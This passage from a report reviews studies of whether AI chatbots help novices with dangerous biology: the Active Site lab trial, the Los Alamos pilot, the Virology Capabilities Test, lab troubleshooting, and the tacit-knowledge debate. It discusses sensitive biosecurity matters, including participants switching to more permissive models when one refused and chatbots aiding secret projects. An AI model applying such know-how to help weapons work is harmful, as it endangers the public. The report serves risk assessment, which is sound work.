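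*Novice Uplift?* argues that the figure is unsurprising because only the long virology task was sensitive enough to trigger safeguards. This overstates the case, since SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the human pathogen test, which covers pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. Participants gained access to Opus 4 halfway through the study, but only 11% of them used it, and anyone it refused could try another model.

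The 89.6% figure is therefore a poor measure of any one company's safeguards. It suggests that a strict model does little to stop someone who can also use a more permissive one, and people outside a study can switch between models just as easily.

### Ten people, known answers

Only ten people answered the questions in the six question-and-answer sets. Their many answers are fairly good evidence of how models affected those ten, but much weaker evidence of how models would affect novices in general. At least one participant mentioned past laboratory work, so not all were complete beginners.

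Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants' expectations could have biased the results, but say that no placebo exists for a language model. That is strictly true, but giving the comparison group a much weaker chatbot would have reduced the problem.

Some participants found test questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench posted online in full. The researchers stopped collecting answers to Humanity's Last Exam early. They continued with LAB-Bench because few of its questions were easy to find, and they relied on participants to follow a request not to look at the answers. Leaked answers cannot explain the whole result, because SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists three of the other sets as non-public. One of these is the human pathogen test, on which people with models scored about four times as high as people without them.

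The exam format is a more serious limitation. Each question fully described a problem that someone else had already noticed. A person working alone has to recognise that something is wrong and decide which details to report, which is where many people in the medical study failed. Several sets also listed possible answers, which real projects rarely provide. One internet-only participant focused on these because eliminating wrong options was easier than working out the right one.

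A correct answer also does not show that someone could carry out the work. Scale Labs says the researchers ran the study only on computers to limit potential harm, and Zhang and colleagues call its relevance to physical laboratories an urgent open question. Hong and colleagues found no comparable gain when novices did laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both studies, concludes that AI is weakening the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones.

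## Novices in a working laboratory

Someone can answer a written question about an experiment correctly and still fail to carry it out. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with chatbots answered the hard questions correctly more than three times as often as novices with search alone. Hong and colleagues put novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and found no such advantage in the main result. About one in 19 novices completed the core tasks with the help of models, compared with about one in 15 with the internet alone.

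The trial took place at Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and is the largest public trial of its kind. Very few people in either group succeeded, so the main result does not rule out a sizeable benefit from the models. The group with models did somewhat better on several smaller measures.

### Eight weeks at the bench

The 153 participants came in for 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all. Half had a background in biological subjects, about a third in other sciences, engineering or mathematics, and the rest in the humanities or other fields. Few had much practical experience, and the average score on a 30-point survey of laboratory experience was under 5.

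The work was a harmless stand-in for making a virus. After a warm-up in measuring small amounts of liquid, participants could attempt four tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA (a molecule related to DNA) in a sample. The first three were the core tasks, and the main measure was whether a participant completed all of them.

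Participants received goals but no methods. Nobody explained the equipment to them, and they had to choose supplies from a list that included unnecessary items. They could try each task as often as they liked. Everyone could use search engines, scientific papers, textbooks and YouTube, and could read online forums but not post on them. The model group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Scientists assessed the finished samples without knowing which group had made them.

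The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because the laboratory was already built and stocked and nobody had to combine the products of the separate tasks. It was harder in others, because its rules forbade participants from emailing a specialist under a false pretext, asking questions on a forum or studying at home, all of which a real attacker could do.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading AI companies set up, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. A finding of no uplift suits those companies, but Hong and colleagues had little room to steer the result because they registered their main measure before the trial began and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group.

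### Four successes against five

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With models (77 people) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 |

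None of these differences was statistically significant. For the three core tasks together, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio was 0.24 to 2.62. The main analysis counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, so neither group could raise its success rate by losing weaker members. Similar numbers dropped out of each group.

The model group was ahead on four of the five tasks but behind on the combined measure, which requires the same person to complete all three core tasks. Of the 14 people with models who produced the virus, only four also completed the other two core tasks, compared with five of nine in the internet-only group.

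Hong and colleagues had expected many more participants to succeed. Their pilot work suggested that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. They expected 53% of the internet-only group to succeed at growing cells, which was close to the actual result. But they also expected 58.5% to assemble the DNA and 42% to produce the virus, and only 18% and 12% did.

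Low success rates reduce a trial's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. At the internet-only group's success rate, this trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

Doubling the odds of success would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%, which is nine or ten people out of 77. But with five successes in the internet-only group, the model group would have needed about 13 for a statistically significant result. The study had only 73% power to detect even a tripling of the odds.

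The result is stronger evidence against a large effect than these power figures suggest, because the model group had four successes rather than nine or ten, while the internet-only group had five. If models doubled the odds of success, the model group would have fewer successes than the internet-only group in only about 8% of such trials, so a doubling is unlikely but possible. On written questions, models multiplied the odds by about four, and an effect that large would be very hard to reconcile with this result.

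### Progress short of the finish

Growing cells was the only core task with enough successes in both groups for a reasonably precise comparison. The success rates were 68.8% and 55.3%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5% (p = 0.025). This second result is weaker than it looks because Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni correction that OpenAI used would have required a p-value below 0.0125.

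People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. This average counts anyone who never succeeded as having taken the whole trial, so it reflects the higher success rate as well as greater speed. Half of the model group had succeeded by day 31, and half of the internet-only group by day 45. Those who succeeded with models typically needed three attempts, compared with four in the internet-only group. The groups did not clearly differ in speed on the other core tasks.

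To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, from starting a task to completing it. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps, all except the final step in assembling DNA. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, reports the same pattern for 16 of 17 steps.

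The steps are not independent, so 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems. Anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a group that starts better will usually stay ahead for several steps. A more suitable analysis, based on how far each person got, put the probability that models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

Part of the difference was that more people in the model group started the tasks. Before doing any laboratory work, a novice has to choose an approach and work out what it requires, and chatbots had helped with this kind of reading and planning in written trials. People who get further in eight weeks might also be more likely to finish with more time, but the trial was too short to test this.

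Hong and colleagues also analysed all five tasks together, accounting for differences in skill between people and using the evidence from each task to inform the estimates for the others. The analysis suggests that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Under this analysis, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

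The combined estimate suggests a benefit, although the raw ratio of 0.79 is in the opposite direction. Most of the successes behind the combined estimate came from measuring liquids and growing cells, where the model group did better. Including these tasks is reasonable because the main measure had only nine successes, but it assumes that help with easier tasks is informative about help with harder ones. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing the data. The combined estimate is still the best single estimate from the trial, and it suggests a modest benefit that could be zero.

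Faster starts without a clear rise in completed work fit Soice and colleagues' warning about public knowledge better than Amodei's warning about knowledge people cannot find by searching. People usually learn to grow cells by watching someone experienced, but more than half of the internet-only group taught themselves to do it from public sources.

### YouTube and fading confidence

People in the model group sent the chatbots an average of 23 prompts a day and did fewer internet searches than the other group. But when the researchers asked at the end which resources had helped, both groups named YouTube most often.

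This does not show that YouTube was more helpful than chatbots as a whole, because the model group could divide its votes among three companies' products. Still, video is plausibly better for teaching some skills, such as keeping work sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, because these are easier to demonstrate than to describe.

Chatbots were least reliable when the task required exact details. On the DNA task, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended unsuitable supplies. This helps explain why the model group's earlier requests for materials were no more likely to be correct. Novices could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they had little chance of spotting an error in a long DNA sequence.

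Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet-only group became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so general discouragement probably does not explain the difference. Only the model group had used the models and seen their mistakes.

Neither the amount of text a person exchanged with the models nor the number of pictures they uploaded predicted success at growing cells. The models may have been little help, but people who were struggling may also have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit. Scores on a test of abstract reasoning predicted success better. A person who scored one standard deviation higher had about 1.9 times the odds of success.

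About 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, although photographing a dish of cells or an unfamiliar machine is an obvious way to ask for help. Hong and colleagues suggest that the four-hour course may not have taught people enough about how to use the models. If so, the trial measured what typical students got from the models of 2025 and understated what a more skilled user could have got.

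### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report their answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
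|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Most forecasters overestimated both how well novices would do and how much models would help. The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. But the virologists also expected the smallest relative gain. Their ratio of 1.3 is close to the combined estimate for the core tasks, so they mainly misjudged what beginners can do in eight weeks. With only 17 virologists, their difference from the other forecasters could be due to chance.

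Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least a trillion dollars of damage. After learning the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

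The change was small partly because an attack requires more than success at laboratory tasks. Similarly, the forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without. This fivefold uplift would have only roughly doubled their original median estimate of the outbreak risk, to 0.7%.

The median forecast for an actual repeat of the study with newer models was that 7% of the model group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low. The forecasters had just learned that they had overestimated the 2025 models, which may have made them overcautious. Parry and colleagues also note that models have improved faster on written tests than most forecasters expected.

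### Ten people at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a much smaller pilot, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly divided ten employees with no laboratory experience into two groups of five. One group had only the internet, while the other also had ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's o1 model.

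The task was to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, which took about three days. People who failed could try once more. A laboratory test then checked whether the protein was there.

| | Internet only (5 people) | With ChatGPT (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Test confirmed the protein | 2 | 3 |

These results are compatible with a large benefit from ChatGPT or none. Even if ChatGPT made no difference, its group would have got at least three of the five confirmed successes half the time. The gap on the first attempt is wider, but chance would produce one at least that large about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped people in both groups who got stuck, so the study did not show what either group could do without their help.

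The observations of how people worked are more useful than the scores. In early sessions, participants used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The researchers switched to o1 with typed questions, which seemed to solve that problem. But some participants found its answers so long that reading them slowed the work.

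Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task had been too easy to reveal uplift, and recommended tasks that hardly anyone can complete without a model. Active Site's trial shows the drawback of such tasks. A trial with a very hard task will detect the effect of a model that turns most novices into competent technicians, but it can easily miss the effect of one that raises the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%. It would need roughly 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

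Their other suggestion, which avoids this problem, is to divide a project into stages and let everyone attempt every stage, even people who failed the previous one. Active Site did this only in part, because nobody could try to produce the virus without first succeeding with the cells.

They also argue that such studies should focus on describing how people use models and stop aiming for statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. Close observation can reveal problems that a success rate would not explain, such as the imaginary red button, but decisions about restricting a model depend on how much difference the model makes, which observation cannot show.

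### Keeping up with new models

Luca Righetti, one of the Active Site trial's two senior authors, discussed its lessons for policy in an essay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but the trial lasted eight weeks and took four people more than a year to prepare and run. Four leading models came out while the trial was under way.

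Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from model releases. Companies would still use quick written tests for each release, and the trials would show how well those tests predict what people can do. Righetti acknowledges that this works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. If a trial finds a danger in a model that people have already downloaded, the company cannot take the model back. Righetti also thinks companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop.

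According to Righetti, the main obstacle to running such trials is a shortage of people who can organise them, rather than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two of the written tests in the online study of novices. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there.

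Active Site says it intends to repeat the trial, but no repeat with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. A repeat could well give a different result, because Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes in the trial's chat logs. The 2025 result is therefore most useful as a baseline for testing newer models. It shows what novices can do in a stocked laboratory with the internet alone, which experts had disagreed about.

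### Novices or trained people

Critics of the trial object that novices are the wrong people to test. A trained biologist can ask a precise question, recognise a wrong answer and carry out good advice, so a model is likely to help trained people cause harm before it can help novices do so. If companies wait until a trial shows that novices can succeed, they may learn of the danger years late.

Past cases give this objection some support. People with graduate training led Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, and a senior biodefence researcher was probably responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. Someone who already has most of the necessary skills may need help with only one or two problems, and models are better at solving a specific problem than at teaching a whole profession.

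The usual argument for focusing on novices is that they far outnumber experts. If one American in a million would commit mass murder given the means, that would be 300 people in a population of 300 million, but only 0.2 among the roughly 200,000 with doctorates in biology. Dangerous novices would then outnumber dangerous biologists by 1,500 to one, so a model that raised a novice's chance of success by one percentage point would increase the total risk more than one that took every biologist from certain failure to certain success.

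The arithmetic is right, but its assumptions are doubtful. Dangerous intentions may not be equally common in both groups, and an organisation that wants a weapon can recruit a biologist or send a member to university, as the past cases suggest. The calculation also depends on a model adding a whole percentage point to a novice's chance of carrying out an attack. The trial tested only some of the necessary skills, under favourable conditions, and did not establish that models increased the completion rate.

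The line between novices and trained people is also less fixed than the argument suggests. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak) argues that people rely too heavily on inexperience as a protection. It estimates that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, whereas learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. The trial supports part of this. Most participants learned to measure liquids and grow cells within eight weeks, but very few completed the whole core sequence. A determined novice with a year to practise could learn more than the students in the trial did.

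The trial cannot show whether experience makes models more useful, because nearly all the participants had little biology experience. Hong and colleagues found no sign that the more experienced participants gained more from the models when growing cells. In OpenAI's planning study, biologists gained more accuracy than students, but the biologists also had a version of GPT-4 that refused less. No published laboratory trial seems to have compared trained biologists with and without a model.

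Such a trial would be difficult to run because specialists are harder to recruit than students, and a researcher with three years' experience differs greatly from one with twenty. Random assignment would balance the groups if there were enough people, but it might be hard to find a hundred suitable specialists. Alternatively, each specialist could do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, with half of them using the model first. This would compare each specialist's results with and without the model, and keep practice from favouring either condition.

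The results of expert trials are also hard to judge. Students can be tested on established methods with known outcomes, but trained people might gain most on original work, where nobody knows in advance what a successful result would be. That work may also be dangerous. Righetti thinks these problems can be solved and wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now, because the designs will take several attempts to get right.

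## Troubleshooting and coaching

Beginners usually fail before they succeed. In the Active Site trial, people who managed to grow cells typically needed three or four attempts, so a lot depended on what they changed after a failure. Help with those changes is the strongest reason to think that a chatbot differs in kind from a search engine. A person can describe or photograph a failed attempt, get suggestions about the cause, try one, report back, and repeat this as needed. Since 2024, models have outscored experts on written tests of this kind of help. In the Active Site trial, however, models often gave novices wrong advice.

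### A loaf that did not rise

Suppose someone's first loaf of bread comes out dense. A search for "dense bread" finds pages that list many causes, such as old yeast, too much flour, a cold kitchen, or a rise that was too short or too long. The lists may be accurate, but nobody who wrote them saw this loaf, so the baker has to work out which cause applies. The pages that explain how to tell may use words like "underproofed", which a beginner would not think to search for.

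The baker can upload a photo of a slice to a chatbot and mention that the dough rose for an hour. The chatbot might ask how warm the kitchen was and, if it was cold, suggest a longer rise. If the next loaf rises well but collapses in the oven, the baker can report this, and the chatbot can use the earlier exchange to suggest a rise time between the first two.

To estimate roughly how many attempts this could save, suppose there are eight equally likely causes and each bake tests one. Working through the list takes 4.5 bakes on average. If a chatbot correctly narrows the list to two, the average falls to 1.5. If it wrongly rules out the true cause, the baker tests two wrong ideas before going back to the other six, and the average rises to 5.5. A chatbot that made this mistake half the time would still lower the overall average to 3.5. In a laboratory, where one attempt can take a week, saving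 even one attempt matters. But the calculation assumes that the person notices when the advice has failed and abandons it.

The chatbot also has only the information the baker provides. A photo does not show how the dough felt, and the baker may not think to mention a new brand of flour. A professional in the kitchen would notice both.

Search engines also lead to forums, where the baker could post the same photo and get good advice from experienced bakers by the next day. Someone planning serious harm can't do this as easily, because strangers might ask what the project is for or report it. The chatbot's advantage over the rest of the internet may therefore be larger for a secret project than for baking, unless the company that runs the chatbot monitors for such requests.

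### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known measure of this kind of help is the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the question sets in the online study of novices. Each of its 322 questions describes a problem in a virology experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next, and 221 include an image. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that many questions came from niche problems the contributing experts had encountered in their own work.

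SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the nonprofit made the test. It recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and nearly six years on average. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions, which other experts reviewed and edited without knowing who wrote them. People without virology expertise then tried to answer the questions using web searches, and SecureBio removed any they got right. It also left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

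SecureBio gave virologists questions from the areas they considered their strongest, and they averaged 22.1%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

| Test-taker | Date of release or testing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own areas | | 22.1% |
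| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before release | June 2026 | about 54% |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from an independent tracker, TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, and the one for GPT-5.6 Sol from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). According to SecureBio, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every virologist who had taken the test, and GPT-5.5 was the second. Progress since then seems to have been slow. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models across its biology tests and no distinct improvement. Imperfect official answers may be part of the reason, since SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently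 disagreed with them.

The all-or-nothing marking of the multiple-choice version probably explains much of why experts scored only 22%. If each question required judging five statements correctly, someone who judged 74% of statements correctly would score 22% (0.74⁵), and someone who judged 85% correctly would score 44%. A model with double an expert's score may therefore be only moderately better at judging each statement. Strict marking still makes some sense for laboratory work, where one wrong detail can ruin an experiment.

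SecureBio offers another explanation, which is that models may match the official answers well because they trained on text by a great many experts. Each official answer is one that a few virologists agreed on, and individual virologists matched it less often than expected. If SecureBio is right, the test partly measures how well a model can predict what experts would agree on, which is usually, but not always, a good guide to fixing an experiment.

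SecureBio kept only test questions that people with a search engine failed to answer, but it does not describe removing questions that chatbots could answer. A group with search alone was therefore almost bound to score badly. The online study found a roughly fivefold gap between novices with models and novices without them, but the gap would probably be smaller on an unfiltered sample of laboratory problems.

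The filter also doesn't prove that the knowledge was missing from the web. SecureBio thinks models pieced it together from papers, forums and patents. If so, the knowledge was public, but a novice could not have found it by searching.

A novice might be unable to ask such precise questions. SecureBio partly accepts this but replies that tutorials, manuals and "endlessly patient" models can bring beginners to the point where they need an expert's advice. That is plausible, but the test does not measure it. Each question already contains the relevant observations, whereas many people in the study of medical symptoms left out facts the model needed.

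### Help in the laboratory

The UK AI Security Institute has its own open-ended troubleshooting questions, which cover common problems in chemistry and biology experiments. In mid-2024, a model beat experts with doctorates on these questions for the first time, and by late 2025 every leading model the Institute tested could do so. The Institute reports that the best scores were almost 90% higher than the experts' in relative terms. The experts scored 44% on the biology questions, so a score 90% higher would be about 84%. Other language models marked the answers, and the Institute says that checking the reliability of such marking remains a major task.

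The Institute also tested whether models could troubleshoot from photographs. It based the questions on what a novice would ask while following a written procedure, such as whether a sample was contaminated or what an instrument reading meant. Until shortly before the report, models did much worse on these questions than a doctoral student would. In mid-2025 they beat the experts, who had scored between 42% and 64% depending on the task. This weakens the objection that a chatbot can only help with problems a novice can describe, although the novice must still decide what to photograph.

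Real photographs may be harder to interpret than those in a test. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 routine tasks built on raw experimental data. OpenAI made them because earlier tests relied on charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may leave out the ambiguity of everyday work.

The Institute reports that, in its internal studies, novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who interacted with the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. But its report does not give the number of participants, their success rate or the results of any internet-only group. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the novices needed the model to succeed. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a model.

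The link between heavier use and success is also hard to interpret. The model's advice may have helped, but people who tried harder may also have asked more questions, and people who got further had more to ask about. Hong and colleagues found no such link among people growing cells, though the two studies may have used different tasks and models. The Institute says it hopes to publish more of its results.

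### Wrong choices or unskilled hands

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reexamined the Active Site trial's chat logs and laboratory notebooks to test whether novices fail because they lack practical skill, as the trial's low success rates seemed to suggest. They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right materials from a list and the right method for joining them before starting the practical work. Making these choices requires only a computer, so a chatbot should have been able to help.

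Choosing the right materials appears to have been harder than the original analysis suggested. In that analysis, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials, and 56 of those requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so most of the failures appeared to have happened at the bench. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of them right, and the notebooks showed that many people then used the wrong ones. The researchers counted again, based on what each person did in their last attempt.

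| Stage | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Had access to models | 77 | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose the right method | | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 44 had chosen correctly by the original count, but only 17 by the recount. The other 31 used materials or a method that could not have worked. The recount raises the success rate among people who chose correctly from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). In the chat logs, the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that model mistakes may account for part of the trial's low uplift.

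The 41% success rate is a best case for novices' practical skill, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Some of the 31 who chose incorrectly would probably have failed anyway. If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12.

Mistakes on the DNA task could have had a large effect on the trial's main result. Ten people with models and four without grew cells and produced the harmless virus but never completed the DNA task, the only other core task. If they had all completed it, 14 people with models and 9 without would have finished every core task, instead of 4 and 5. That difference could still have been due to chance, but it would have favoured the group with models.

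The recount covers only the people with models, which limits what we can learn from it about uplift. The internet-only group succeeded at the DNA task about as often. If that group made as many wrong choices, the models were no better than searching. If it made fewer, the models may have led people away from answers they would otherwise have found. Recounting the internet-only group's choices from its notebooks in the same way would help settle this. It would also correct the trial's earlier finding that the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates, which relied on the same generous definition of "right".

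The recount also casts doubt on the idea that conversation fixes mistakes. It was based on each participant's last attempt, and participants could retry as often as they liked for eight weeks. Twenty-seven people were still using the wrong materials when they gave up or ran out of time, probably because a failed attempt gave them no clear sign of its cause. To a novice, a failure caused by wrong materials may look just like one caused by poor technique, and a chatbot that has already approved the materials may then suggest improving the technique.

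Rodriguez and colleagues found that a 2026 model recommended the right materials and method for the same step, and that mid-2025 models handled badly written questions much less well. This matters greatly for novices, who often leave out information or ask about the wrong thing. A new trial could therefore find more uplift, as the researchers suggest. However, better advice on this step would not change the practical work, at which 17 of the 29 people who had chosen correctly still failed.

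### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Whether a better-informed novice can do the practical work depends largely on tacit knowledge. SecureBio scientists addressed this in an October 2026 essay on what they call the myth of the tacit knowledge barrier. Jia and colleagues note that tacit knowledge includes expert judgment that someone could write down but usually hasn't, physical skill such as a steady hand, and knowledge spread across a group whose members each understand part of the work.

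A chatbot should help most with the judgment that usually goes unwritten, because parts of it appear in forum posts and papers. The Virology Capabilities Test mainly measures this kind of judgment. A chatbot can do little for poor manual technique, although a video may help. Revill and Jefferson (2023) describe how information and communications technology had already contributed to a partial erosion of tacit knowledge, so chatbots continue an older trend.

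Jia and colleagues argue that people treat very different skills as a single barrier, which makes it look higher than it is.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
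| Diagnosing undocumented failures | Years |

Jia and colleagues say that the simplest route to causing harm requires only basic skills, which many people already have. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology. Jia and colleagues add that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error.

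The student numbers are weak evidence about people working alone, because most of those students had teachers and a working laboratory. The essay also mentions amateurs, including teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home, and they are more relevant. So are the 26 people in the Active Site trial who completed the DNA task without a mentor, 14 of whom also had no model. The essay's case depends most on its claim about the simplest route, which outsiders can hardly check because publishing detailed evidence for it would be dangerous.

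Other writers think that instructions cannot replace practice under a mentor. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship and could not come from reading the entire internet, because delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and sense memory. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories of the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, argues in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* that access to technology was never the main barrier to making such weapons. She thinks many people see that the equipment and materials are sold commercially for legitimate research and wrongly conclude that the weapons must be easy to make.

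A further objection is that a written procedure can fail outside the place where it was developed, because water, equipment, supplies or staff differ. Someone who moves it to a new laboratory has to adapt it, often without knowing which difference matters.

Chatbots weaken this objection more than web pages do, because the user can describe the local conditions and ask what to change. But a chatbot depends on what the novice reports or photographs, so it can miss unnoticed errors that a mentor standing beside the novice could see. The lessons of state weapons programmes may also apply only partly to individuals, since a government that wants reliable weapons in quantity needs more skill than a person who would settle for one crude weapon that works.

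People who think language models can replace tacit knowledge sometimes claim more than the written tests show. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, titled part of its interview with the biosecurity specialist Richard Moulange "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier". The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, says language models can "substitute for previously tacit knowledge acquired with decades of experience". The test scores support this for written diagnosis, but not for noticing problems at the bench or for physical skill, which the tests leave out.

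The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of a mentor's value comes from conversation. A trial could measure this by giving one group a chatbot, another an expert who answers only by message, and a third an expert in the room. If the second group did almost as well as the third, a chatbot that was accurate enough could replace most of what a mentor provides. No published trial seems to have made this comparison.

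Automation might reduce the need for manual skill without teaching it. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI systems turn plain-language requests into experiments and operate the instruments. Users need less practical expertise than usual, but people built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, and stepped in when equipment failed. Turner points out that the demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals, and did not show that novices could do dangerous work with the system.

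### Encouragement and persistence

A chatbot may also help people persist. It answers at any hour, keeps answering basic questions, and usually offers another suggestion after a failure. A person who would otherwise have stopped might try again, even if the suggestion was worthless.

If a trial records only who succeeded, researchers cannot tell whether a chatbot made people better at the task or just more persistent. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a person gives up after three failures, for an overall chance of 27%. If encouragement keeps the person going for six attempts, the overall chance rises to 47%. Better advice that raised the chance per attempt from 10% to 19% would also give 47% over three attempts.

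No published trial appears to have measured encouragement separately. The closest evidence comes from the Active Site trial, where similar numbers dropped out of each group and people in both reported similar effort and frustration. This suggests that chatbots did not affect persistence much there. But participants had scheduled sessions and worked around other people in a laboratory, which may have kept them going anyway. Encouragement could matter more to someone working alone and in secret.

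The Institute found that people who used the model more succeeded more often. This could be because encouragement from the model kept them trying, or equally because it gave them better advice. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a group whose chatbot offered encouragement and helped people plan their next session but gave no technical information. They would also have to count attempts and record when people stopped.

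Encouragement can also hinder a person who is taking the wrong approach. The 27 people who were still using the wrong materials in their last attempt needed a reason to doubt their choice more than encouragement to try again. The graders of Anthropic's planning trial saw a model develop unworkable ideas in detail without questioning them. A chatbot that did this in a laboratory could keep a novice working for weeks on an experiment that could never succeed.

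## Hacking exercises with and without AI

Hacking requires neither manual dexterity nor a laboratory, so people might find a chatbot's advice easier to apply than Active Site's novices did. RAND tested this in a randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), with 157 people of limited hacking skill. Again, AI did not clearly increase the number of tasks people completed. Within months, however, newer AI systems solved the same challenges with almost no human help.

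### RAND's trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Some participants were novices, and others had technical backgrounds, some of them in cybersecurity. Only half of the participants could use AI chatbots. The chatbots ran on leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on some older ones.

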